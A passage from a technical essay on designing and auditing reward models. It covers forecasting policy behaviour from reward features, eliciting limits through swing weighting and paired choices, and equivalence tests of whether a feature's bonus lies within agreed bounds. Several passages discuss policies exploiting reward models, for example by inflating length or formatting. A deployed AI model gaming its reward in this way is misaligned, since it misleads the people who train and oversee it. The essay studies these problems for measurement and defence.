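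They also tried to forecast behaviour from the size of each feature's influence, which they measured by deleting the feature from a response and recording the drop in score. These measurements explained only 50%. The difference between them and the covariance came mainly from length, where they explained 7% and the covariance 84%. Raising the reward for headers also raised the scores of the longer responses that tended to contain them, and the deletions did not capture this effect.

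So the behavioural view is right that measuring the size of each feature's influence separately leaves out much of what a policy will do. But designers can learn a good deal about a policy's behaviour before training it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the same forecast explained 66% of the change.

They also ranked the six altered reward models by the gap between the reward the policy earned and the scores that stronger reward models gave its answers. The forecast's rank correlation with this ranking was 0.94 after 20 to 30 steps but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200, so a team that stopped after 30 steps would have ordered the changes wrongly. The ranking of the three replacement reward models did not reverse.

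The policies moved furthest when the researchers cut the reward for headers, which the starting policies already used heavily. Designers who think a feature is rewarded too much will usually want a cut like this, so they need longer runs, or at least a new forecast partway through. These results all come from one family of small policies with 1.7 billion parameters.

The formula for the optimal policy cannot fully replace training either. It implies that quadrupling β reduces the eventual change in formatting to a quarter, but in Wang and colleagues' runs the change fell only to about half. The speed of the initial change hardly depended on β.

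Developers can also monitor a run before it ends. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* checked each of the 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during training against an answer key. The average reward stayed slightly below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, which ruled out growing exploitation of the reward. This check only works for questions with known answers, and few people would agree on an answer key for politeness.

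### Separating the reward from other causes

A policy's behaviour depends on its starting point, its fine-tuning data, its instructions and the strength of optimisation, as well as on the reward. If a policy cites sources in 97% of its answers, the bonus for citations may be too large, β may be too small, or the fine-tuning examples may have been full of references. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and OpenAI could only offer a judgement about how much each had mattered.

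Controlled comparisons can separate these causes. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies without the length penalty, and Wang and colleagues continued training each starting policy on an unaltered reward. OpenAI compared goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy personality and found that the habit had spread.

A defender of the behavioural view can add that users are no better off if excessive citations come from the data instead of the reward, so the designers should act in either case. That is true, but the designers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Raising β would reduce citations, but it would also weaken the incentive to be accurate.

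### Who decides how much is too much

Training can show that a bonus of 0.15 leads to citations in 53% of answers, but not whether 53% is too many. Lamparth and colleagues' checklist has the same gap, because it requires a measure of true quality and a list of unwanted features. OpenAI had favourable ratings from users when it launched the GPT-4o update, but later decided that those ratings were a poor guide. Designers can use the behavioural view to learn where to apply a limit, but they still have to get the limit from their own judgement or other people's.

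Its defenders can reply that limits on behaviour are at least easier to set. A designer can read a hundred answers and judge whether too many contain references, but hardly anyone has an opinion on whether a bonus should be 0.098 or 0.15. A limit on the citation rate also keeps its meaning when the scale of the scores changes.

This is a good reason to add limits on behaviour, but not to drop limits on the reward model. Developers reuse reward models. Skywork's, for example, are public, and Skywork can't test every policy that others will train with them. With a bonus of 0.5 for sources, a policy trained with β at 0.5 could meet the 40% limit, while one trained with β at 0.1 could far exceed it. In both cases the reward model gives sources half the weight of a factual error, and its makers could have found that out before anyone trained either policy.

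## Whether people can say what size they want

A designer who limits either the bonus for sources or the citation rate has to name a number. Designers who prefer to follow their users could ask them directly how much each feature should count, which would be cheaper than collecting millions of votes. These methods all assume that people can say how much influence they want a feature to have. Research on judgement gives some reasons to doubt this, but also shows that some ways of asking work better than others.

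### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, provides the most relevant test. It compares the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 AI responses, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was to them that an AI model's responses were factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

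The sliders alone would not help a designer much, because people mostly said that everything mattered. The average importance was 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which compare each person's rating of an attribute with that person's average rating across seven attributes.

They wanted to know whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured the attribute in three ways, and the answer depended on which they used. The first measure was a text feature chosen to match the survey question. For factuality, it was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words. The second combined 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions of the attribute. The third was the average impression that other participants had of the chatbot that wrote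 the response. The table shows how many more rating points people gave for an increase in the attribute when their priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of the attribute | Extra rating points |
|---|---|
| One matching text feature | 0.00 |
| Combination of 12 text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the chatbot | 0.85 |

Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, whereas figures and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed. Someone who says that facts matter most and then rewards length may therefore be sincere, so the zero in the first row doesn't show that people were wrong about themselves.

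The result in the last row is better evidence that people know their priorities. The link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with impressions of a different attribute, so it was also specific to each attribute. But this measure describes whole chatbots, and a reward model has to score individual responses. The effect is also small compared with the spread in one person's ratings of the answers to a single message, which was typically 52 points.

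People's comments about something concrete, the length of answers, were more useful. Participants could write feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched it for requests for shorter or longer answers. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answers earned 5.56 more points. That gain was 0.78 points smaller for each standard deviation by which a person's requests in other conversations leaned further towards shorter answers. The link remained when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations, and the relative priorities added nothing detectable to it. The size of the link is uncertain because the search rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader found. A request for shorter answers also gives only a direction, so a designer can't work out from it how many points to deduct for an extra hundred words.

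The ratings did not yield a reliable number for each person either. People seemed to differ in how much they rewarded length. But when the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights of the text features separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated people with stable weights produced correlations almost as low, so the likely problem is too few conversations per person (the median was six). Personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points.

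All of these results come from one dataset, and a second test would need new data. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting to users' changing preferences, reports that no other public dataset combines a survey of each person's preferences with that person's numerical ratings of several answers to the same prompt.

### Reported weights and recovered weights

Psychologists have compared the weights people report with the weights implied by their judgements since at least 1971, when Slovic and Lichtenstein wrote about the subject. To find the implied weights, researchers fit a linear formula to many of a person's judgements, as in the regressions on reward model scores.

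In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) gathered results from 78 papers that used this method. Participants made 88 judgements each on average, far more than PRISM's participants did. The fitted formulas had an average correlation of 0.80 with people's judgements, which leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained. Some of that is probably because people apply slightly different weights from one case to the next, and someone who does this has no exact weight to report.

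Estimates of how well people know their own weights vary widely. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices among hypothetical schools that differed in seven respects, such as graduation rate and test scores. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. The method is noisy, so even simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.79 in the first study, but real participants reached 0.52. The two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of decisions.

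Morris, Carlson and colleagues got much better results in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Their participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Morris and colleagues argue that many older studies understated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the information, when many people use shortcuts. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

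Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table, which probably made them easier to notice. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to notice on their own that it is long or flattering.

Even these high correlations are weak evidence that people reported the right sizes, because someone who reported every weight at half its true value would still have a correlation of 1. The average difference between reported and fitted weights is more informative. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films. If correcting a factual error had a weight of 1 on that scale, the designers in the citation example would want sources to have a weight between 0.02 and 0.15, so an error of 0.13 would be as wide as the whole range.

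### Why importance needs a range

"How important is politeness?" has no answer until the person knows which answers are being compared. Decision analysts usually score an option as

value = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …,

where each v runs from 0 for the worst option on some attribute to 1 for the best, and k is the weight of that attribute. The weight is therefore the value of going from the worst to the best. If the worst answer is insulting, making it courteous might be worth twice as much as correcting a factual error. If the worst answer is merely plain, the same improvement might be worth a tenth of an error. The weight differs by a factor of 20 although the person's tastes are the same.

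Recovered weights also depend on the range of levels offered. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated each attribute's weight from the difference in value between its best and worst levels. A narrower range of graduation rates would have given that attribute a smaller weight, even if parents cared just as much about each percentage point.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) uses a hypothetical car buyer to show what can go wrong. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the most expensive is the best in every other respect. If the buyer rescales each attribute so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0 because of a $200 difference in price. A proper adjustment for the narrow range of prices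 would cut the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car would then win by 8.2 to 1.8.

When the ranges of attributes change, people tend to adjust their weights less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* by changing the ranges. Monat reports that the average adjustment in their results was 0.34, on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment.

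The wording of the question matters. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they rated the improvement from worst to best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they traded one attribute against another. Even 0.62 isn't always enough. With the partly adjusted weights Monat gives for that level, the cheapest car still scores higher, 5.07 to 4.94, although he designed the example to be difficult.

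*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggests a more charitable explanation for the failure to adjust, which is that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when somebody alters the list of options. A designer who says that politeness matters a little may be thinking of the range from curt to courteous. Monat would build on this habit by setting the ends of each scale from experience instead of from the options at hand. Designers could then keep their weights when the audit responses change, but they would have to write the ends down, because a colleague's range may include much ruder answers.

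### Swing weighting, step by step

Swing weighting means rating improvements from worst to best. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version, which the designers of the question-answering assistant could use as follows.

The designers first agree on a worst and a best level for each feature. For accuracy, these might be three factual errors and none; for citations, no sources and three relevant ones; and for politeness, a curt answer and a courteous one. Each designer then imagines an answer at the worst level on all three features, picks the improvement they would make first, and ranks the others in the same way.

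The top improvement gets 100 points. Each designer gives the others between 0 and 100, where 50 means half as valuable as the top one. Dividing by the total turns the points into weights. Here is one possible result. In the last column, three errors are assumed to be three times as bad as one.

| Improvement | Points | Weight | Value in factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three errors to none | 100 | 0.917 | 3 |
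| No sources to three relevant ones | 5 | 0.046 | 0.15 |
| Curt to courteous | 4 | 0.037 | 0.12 |

The 5 points for sources match the designers' upper limit of 0.15 of an error. Someone who thinks in round numbers might have entered 10, which is twice that limit. The designers' lower limit of 0.02 equals two thirds of a point, which hardly anyone would think of entering. The exercise would work better if the accuracy improvement went from one error to none, because the limits would then be 2 and 15 points.

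Running it with both versions is also a useful check. If a designer gives sources 5 points both times, they value them at 0.15 of an error the first time and 0.05 the second, so the answer depends more on the form than on a settled opinion.

Ratings may also bunch together. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, asked 459 people with diabetes about seven features of glucose monitors, such as cost and precision. With swing weighting, the average weight of the most important feature was only 1.4 times that of the least important. If the designers' points were that close together, sources would get at least 71 points, making three sources worth more than two factual errors. Designers would probably notice a result that absurd, but might miss a milder version.

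### Asking for an exchange

Instead of using scales, designers could ask one another how many extra citations would excuse one error. An answer of seven implies an exchange rate of about 0.14 errors per citation. Trade-offs of this kind did best in Fischer's comparison.

When asked how many citations would make up for one error, people may most often answer that no number would. This is a legitimate answer, because if all citations together can offset at most 0.15 of an error, even a hundred shouldn't make up for one. The question can't reveal such a limit because it is framed as if every citation added the same amount.

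Using a smaller mistake in the comparison may help. A designer could say how serious a mistake they would overlook in an answer with good sources before preferring a flawless answer without any. If the most they would overlook is one misspelt name, and they consider ten misspelt names as bad as one factual error, then sources are worth about 0.1 of an error. This approach requires a second judgement, which could also be wrong.

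Answers to such questions may also conflict with what the same person chooses. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a large body of evidence that people give systematically different answers to logically equivalent questions. A designer who says that seven citations would make up for one error should be indifferent between an accurate answer without sources and an answer with one error and seven sources. But they might choose the accurate one without hesitation when shown the two side by side.

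### Choosing between constructed pairs

That last comparison is one way to find out what people want. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers vary the options in planned ways, ask people to choose between them, and use the choices to estimate how much weight they give each feature, without asking them to state a number.

Whichello and colleagues gave the same patients 12 such choices, and the patients found them easier than swing weighting. Cost and precision ranked highest with both methods, but the choices implied that the most important feature mattered 14.9 times as much as the least important, compared with 1.4 times under swing weighting. When Veldwijk and colleagues compared the methods among 307 people with lung cancer, survival ranked first with both, and the choices again produced larger differences between weights. Agreement between each patient's two rankings was only moderate.

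So the methods gave the same result for what mattered most, but different results for how much more it mattered. That difference matters most to a designer who already accepts a feature's direction and wants to set its size. Whichello and colleagues consider the choices more informative because they separate the features more clearly, but a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. People who simplify a choice by looking at one or two features will seem to care very little about the rest.

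Small bonuses are also hard to estimate from choices. On a scale where an error is worth 1.0, the designers' limits of 0.15 and 0.02 for sources correspond to win rates of 53.7% and 50.5%. Telling these apart reliably takes about 1,900 independent choices, but ten designers making 88 choices each would produce only 880.

Careful judges would need to make fewer choices. A value of 1.0 for an error implies that people pick the accurate answer only 73% of the time. If designers who check the facts pick it 95% of the time, an error is worth about 3 points on their scale. They would then pick an answer with sources over the same answer without them 61% of the time if sources are worth 0.15 of an error, and 51.5% of the time if they are worth 0.02. About 210 choices could separate these two values. Designers can do better still by pairing sources with errors of different seriousness and noting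 how serious an error must be before each person rejects the answer with sources. Someone who accepts a misspelt name for the sake of sources, but not a wrong date, values sources more than a correctly spelt name and less than a correct date.

### How far this applies to designers

None of these researchers studied people who design reward models. Their participants were users, patients, parents and members of the public, and most answered once in a short survey. Designers know the subject, are few enough to discuss their answers with each other, and can change a number if it gives bad results.

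Expertise may help less than one would expect. Morris and colleagues found no relation between people's experience of choosing homes or films and how accurately they reported their weights. Cash and Oppenheimer found that parents of high school students had about as much difficulty as a general sample. But experience of renting homes is very different from professional knowledge of reward models, so designers could still do better.

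Letting designers revise their limits is more promising. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the most effective feedback was information about how the task worked. For designers, the equivalent might be a forecast of how often the policy would cite sources under each limit they propose. But unlike the tasks in those experiments, setting a limit on politeness has no correct answer, so revision could make designers more consistent without bringing them closer to a limit they would endorse a year later.

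The studies of reported weights test whether people can describe choices they have already made, but a designer who sets a limit is deciding how a model should treat other people. The designer may reasonably want sources to count for more or less than they do in the designer's own reading. A direct study would ask designers for limits in several ways, have them judge constructed pairs, and repeat both steps some months later with different ranges.

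Until someone does that, designers can compare methods themselves. Suppose a team's upper limit for sources is 0.30 of an error by swing weighting, 0.15 by exchange and 0.08 by paired choices. They can't defend 0.15 as the exact limit. But the bonus in their reward model is worth 0.5 of an error, which is too much by all three methods, so they can reduce it without deciding which method to trust. If the bonus were worth 0.2 of an error, they would have to decide that first.

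## Testing whether an influence lies within agreed limits

Suppose the designers keep their limits of 0.02 and 0.15 on the bonus for sources and correct the reward model, which had been adding 0.5. They measure the bonus again on a sample of counterfactual pairs and get 0.08. That is within the limits, but another sample would have given a different figure, so the true bonus could still be outside them. The designers need a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough to conclude that the true bonus is within the limits.

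First they have to restore the scale of the scores, which the correction may have changed. The limits assume that correcting a factual error is worth 1.0. If it is now worth 0.8, they should divide every score by 0.8 before testing. Scales also differ between reward models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a few hand-labelled prompts to choose how far apart two scores could be and still count as equivalent. The threshold was 10 points for two Skywork reward models and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

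### Why a test against zero misleads

The usual statistical test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true bonus were zero. If the difference in score between the two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.6 across pairs, then with 400 pairs the standard error of the average is 0.6 / √400 = 0.03. An estimate of 0.08 is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the test flags a bonus that the designers are happy with. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.06 and the same estimate is not significantly different from zero, so the designers might conclude that the bonus is acceptable. With 25 pairs, even an estimate of 0.20 would not be flagged, so a reward model is more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer pairs.

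Researchers often read a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test. Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials and points out that with that many trials, even an effect far too small to matter will differ significantly from chance.

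### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It treats the influence as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Schuirmann described the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, in a 1987 paper on comparing drugs, and Lakens later wrote a guide to it for psychologists. For the citation bonus, the designers try to reject two hypotheses:

- the true bonus is 0.02 or less;
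- the true bonus is 0.15 or more.

They calculate

t_low = (estimate − 0.02) / standard error,

t_high = (0.15 − estimate) / standard error,

and the reward model passes only if both exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level in a large sample. With 400 pairs the values are 2.0 and 2.3, so it passes. With 100 pairs they are 1.0 and 1.2, so it doesn't.

Equivalently, the reward model passes if the 90% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of wrongly passing a reward model above 5%. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, at most one of the two hypotheses can be true, because a bonus can't be both too small and too large.

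Most equivalence tests check whether a difference is negligible, so their range includes "no difference". For example, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the standard for generic drugs, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio between the new drug and the old one to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. The range for sources excludes zero, so a reward model that ignored sources would fail. Lakens allows asymmetric limits, and the arithmetic doesn't require zero to lie between them.

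### Passing, failing high, failing low and not knowing

The table applies both kinds of test to several possible results, all with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Estimated bonus | Pairs | 90% interval | Test against the range | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 400 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Passes | Flags it |
| 0.08 | 100 | −0.02 to 0.18 | Inconclusive | Does not flag it |
| 0.20 | 25 | 0.00 to 0.40 | Inconclusive | Does not flag it |
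| 0.25 | 400 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Fails high | Flags it |
| −0.05 | 400 | −0.10 to 0.00 | Fails low | Does not flag it |

A reward model fails high when the whole interval is above 0.15, which means that the correction was too weak and the designers can strengthen it. It fails low when the whole interval is below 0.02, which means that they overcorrected and should restore part of the bonus. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the usual test against zero, because the reward model probably penalises sources, yet the test would indicate that the correction had removed the bias cleanly.

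An inconclusive result means there are too few pairs to tell whether the influence lies within the limits, so the remedy is to collect more pairs rather than correct the reward model again. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), from a different part of machine learning, uses the same three-way rule and declares a difference only if the interval lies completely outside the limits. Sometimes an inconclusive interval crosses only one limit. With an estimate of 0.14 and 400 pairs, for instance, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.19. The bonus is clearly not too small, so the designers could reasonably shrink it a little instead of collecting the thousands of pairs needed to tell whether it is above or below 0.15.

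### How many pairs the test needs

With 100 pairs, no reward model could have passed, because the interval would be about 0.20 wide whatever the estimate and the agreed range is only 0.13 wide. A pass is possible only with at least 231 pairs.

Even 400 pairs left a lot to luck. If the true bonus is 0.08, a sample of that size produces an interval inside the limits only about 39% of the time. Lakens gives a formula for planning a larger one, which for paired data comes to

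n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × standard deviation / h]²,

where h is half the width of the range. This gives an 80% chance of passing when the true value is exactly in the middle. Here h is 0.065, so n is about 730. For a true bonus of 0.08, slightly off centre, the figure is about 750.

The number of pairs needed rises quickly as the true bonus nears a limit. At 0.14, it would take about 22,000 pairs to have the same chance of passing. Designers correcting a reward model should therefore aim for the middle of their range rather than just inside the edge. Narrow ranges also require more pairs. Showing that a feature's influence is within 0.02 of zero would take about 7,700, so an audit for complete removal can require ten times as much data as an audit for a modest bonus.

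At the rate that Reber and colleagues paid for rewriting film reviews twice, 750 pairs would cost about two dollars. Finding enough suitable prompts is a bigger problem than cost, and writing several pairs for each prompt adds less information than the number of pairs suggests. Suppose the 400 pairs came from 100 prompts, four from each, and differences within a prompt had a correlation of 0.3. The 400 pairs would carry as much information as about 210 independent pairs. The interval would run from 0.01 to 0.15, and the result would be inconclusive. The usual solution, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also uses, is to calculate standard errors by resampling whole groups of related items.

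### Limits that the data did not choose

Running the test backwards, to find the tightest limits the data would support, can be informative. With 400 pairs, the designers could say that they had ruled out a bonus above 0.13. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which reports margins of this kind for language models acting as judges, warns that they only exclude effects larger than the margin and don't establish equivalence. One of its comparisons has 33 items, an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations and a margin of ±0.43. The paper treats results like this as inconclusive because nobody would have chosen so wide a margin in advance.

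*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) notes that the 5% guarantee applies only to the limits the analyst specified, and those limits may be hard to defend.

Two common ways to avoid choosing a limit would suit designers badly. When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason for a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have the resources to detect. This would give a team with 100 pairs a tolerance of about ±0.18, and teams with smaller budgets would have more lenient limits. *Relative Bias* (2025), which applies two one-sided tests to the biases of language models, bases its threshold on how much a set of baseline models differ from one another. A reward model judged this way could pass because the models it was compared with had the same fault.

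### Different prompts and several features

The designers may want different limits for different kinds of question, such as 0.05 to 0.30 for questions about health and 0 to 0.05 for casual conversation. They then have to test each kind separately. Suppose half the audit responses were about health and half were casual conversation, and sources added nothing to the reward for the health responses but 0.16 for the casual ones. The overall average would be 0.08, which passes the original test even though the influence is outside the new limits for both kinds of question.

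Differences between domains are common. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 26 reward models on several kinds of task and found that superficial changes did little harm in mathematics and code but much more in chat and safety. The number of pairs for each kind of prompt should depend on the width of its range, not on how common that kind of prompt is. With the same standard deviation as before, the health questions would need about 200 pairs and the casual ones about 4,900.

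Suppose next that the designers have limits for ten features and will release the reward model only if it passes on all of them. They can still test each feature at the 5% level, because to release a faulty model they would have to wrongly pass the faulty feature, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) gives this reason for leaving three equivalence tests uncorrected.

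A good reward model is more likely to be rejected when it must pass several tests. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an acceptable influence, a model with ten acceptable influences will pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the designers would need about 1,300 pairs for each feature instead of 730.

The reasoning changes if they search many features for faults and report each one they find, because some features' influence will then look excessive by chance. Zang and colleagues address this in their ten tests by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported faults.

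### Single responses outside the range

A standard deviation of 0.6 is large next to an average of 0.08. If the differences follow a normal distribution, only about 9% of the pairs fall between 0.02 and 0.15. Adding sources lowers the score in about 45% of the pairs and raises it by more than half the value of an error in about 24%. The reward model therefore passes on average, even though it scores most individual answers in a way the designers didn't intend.

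Limits meant for the average would be unreasonable for every single answer. The designers could set a looser limit for single answers, such as allowing at most 10% of them to gain more than 0.5 from sources. This limit needs its own test, which again presumes that the reward model fails unless the sample shows otherwise. To pass, the reward model could have no more than about 29 answers above 0.5 in a sample of 400. The expected number here is 97, so it would fail.

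Some of that spread comes from the rewriter, and the designers can measure how much by having it rewrite the same answers several times. If repeated rewrites of one answer produced differences with a standard deviation of 0.4, the bonus itself would have a standard deviation across answers of √(0.6² − 0.4²), or about 0.45. The share of answers gaining more than 0.5 would then be about 17%, which is still too high.

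Viswanathan and colleagues measure something similar. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. A user who asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner could accept any singles or doubles champion. One Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

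They choose a tolerance ε and define

specificity = 1 − P(|r(A) − r(B)| > ε, given that A and B are equally good),

discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + ε, given that A is better).

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. The researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt, set ε at 0.10, or about a tenth of the spread, and applied these measures to prompts with several correct answers each. Four well-known reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%, so more than half the time they separated answers that should have tied. The researchers chose 0.10 mainly because it gave the uncorrected scores their best results, so it doesn't represent anyone's view of how large a difference is acceptable.

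Their remedy is to group the scores into bins. They run the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, which shows how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other, and replace each score with its group's rank. Specificity rose for all four reward models, from 41% to 79% in the best case, though in that case discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. In 24 comparisons of policies trained on binned and original scores, binning gave a clear improvement in 10 and no clear loss in the others.

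Specificity tests whether the change in reward stays within a tolerance of −ε to ε, so a reward model that gave no bonus for sources would score perfectly. The designers could adapt the two measures by finding the share of pairs in which sources add more than 0.02 and the share in which they add more than 0.15. Binning, like a threshold, turns a small bonus into nothing or a whole step, so the designers would have to measure the bonus again after binning.

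### Errors in the rewritten pairs

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between samples. If the rewriter makes the same mistake in every pair, adding more pairs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

One such mistake is failing to change the feature. Suppose the true bonus is 0.18, but in a fifth of the pairs the rewriter doesn't add any sources. The average difference would be 0.144, which is inside the limits. Someone should therefore check that both versions are as intended before looking at the scores.

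The rewriter may change other things along with the feature. Rewriting twice removes its general style from the comparison, but not changes tied to the feature, such as a cautious sentence added whenever it adds a source. To estimate the remaining error, the designers can edit some of the answers by a fixed rule, such as deleting only the references, and compare the results with the rewriter's. If they believe the error could be as large as 0.02 in either direction, they should narrow the limits by that amount, to 0.04 and 0.13. The interval from 400 pairs, 0.03 to 0.13, would then fail because it extends below the new lower limit. With 750 pairs and the same estimate, the interval would be 0.044 to 0.116 and would pass.

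Equivalence tests can also check whether the rewrites preserve quality. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, changed the length and tone of answers to study language models acting as judges. They had people rate 250 rewritten pairs and tested whether average quality stayed the same to within 0.30 on a five-point scale. An equivalence test was the right choice because a non-significant difference would not have shown that the rewrites preserved quality. Designers with an upper limit of 0.15 of an error would probably want a tighter margin.

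### What existing tools test

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published equivalence test of a feature's influence in a reward model. The definitions in *Reward Auditor* come close. Zang and colleagues take pairs in which one answer is known to be better and calculate the reward model's confidence in it, σ(r(better) − r(worse)). They then apply one of ten alterations, five to the prompt (such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link) and five to the responses (such as added length, synonyms or translation). They call a reward model suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m.

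The test they run is different from this definition. Its null hypothesis is that confidence doesn't fall at all, and a reward model fails only if two things are true:

p < 0.05 and estimated effect > m.

The test compares the margin with the estimate rather than with an interval, so uncertainty in the estimate favours the reward model. A bad reward model can pass because the sample is small, as it can in an ordinary test against zero. In their training experiment, Zang and colleagues also set the margin, m, to the largest effect among ten reward models that was not significant. More data would have made smaller effects significant and so tended to lower the margin.

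Their effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. A careless rewriter increases that standard deviation, so the same average fall produces a smaller effect size. The test also counts only falls in confidence as faults. When they reformatted responses with headings and lists, one Skywork model became more confident in the better answers by 0.49 standard deviations, and this did not count as a fault. The method may also miss an excessive bonus. If the alteration adds the same feature to both answers and both gain 5 points, the difference between their scores stays the same.

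*Reward Auditor* therefore tests for invariance, with a margin that stops it from reporting trivial effects. Its results still suggest that effect size is worth measuring. Zang and colleagues trained two policies with each of ten reward models, the first under normal conditions and the second with altered prompts and responses. The larger a reward model's measured effects, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy correlated with this outcome at only −0.26.

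The closest published practice comes from tests of models used as judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each permitted verdict and seven ordinary language models. They added cues that should not matter, such as an emotional tone or a claim that most people prefer one answer, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was sent twice. They report a bias if the whole 95% interval for this excess is above 5 verdicts in 100, no bias if the whole interval is below 5, and an unclear result otherwise. They acknowledge that the threshold of 5 is a judgement call and repeat the analysis with 2 and 10.

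Their results show why the unclear category matters. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight models, with three in twelve tests. But seven of its other tests were unclear, because it often changed its verdict for no reason, which widened the intervals. A rule that counted only confirmed biases would have ranked the noisiest model best.

This tests against a real limit, but only an upper one, and zero is always the ideal. It also counts changed verdicts, so it can miss a shift in the underlying score. With several of the cues, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without its verdict changing. Lukassen and colleagues note that such shifts matter when the probability is used as a reward in training.

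Designers can apply the same reasoning to the policy they eventually train, but the unit of analysis is then a training run rather than an answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) uses five runs per condition to test whether a faulty reward for programming tasks reduces the policy's ability. It concludes that the loss is below 1.5 percentage points for small models and short training, but does not claim that the loss is zero.

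These methods would need little change to test whether an influence lies within a range. The designers could score one set of pairs that differ only in sources and another set that differ only in one factual error. They would check that the average gain from sources is significantly more than 0.02 times the average gain from correcting the error, and significantly less than 0.15 times. The result would not depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose the average gain was 0.08 from sources, with a standard error of 0.03, and 1.0 from corrections, with a standard error of 0.05. Accounting for the uncertainty about the corrections would lower the test statistic for the upper limit only from 2.33 to 2.26, and the reward model would still pass.
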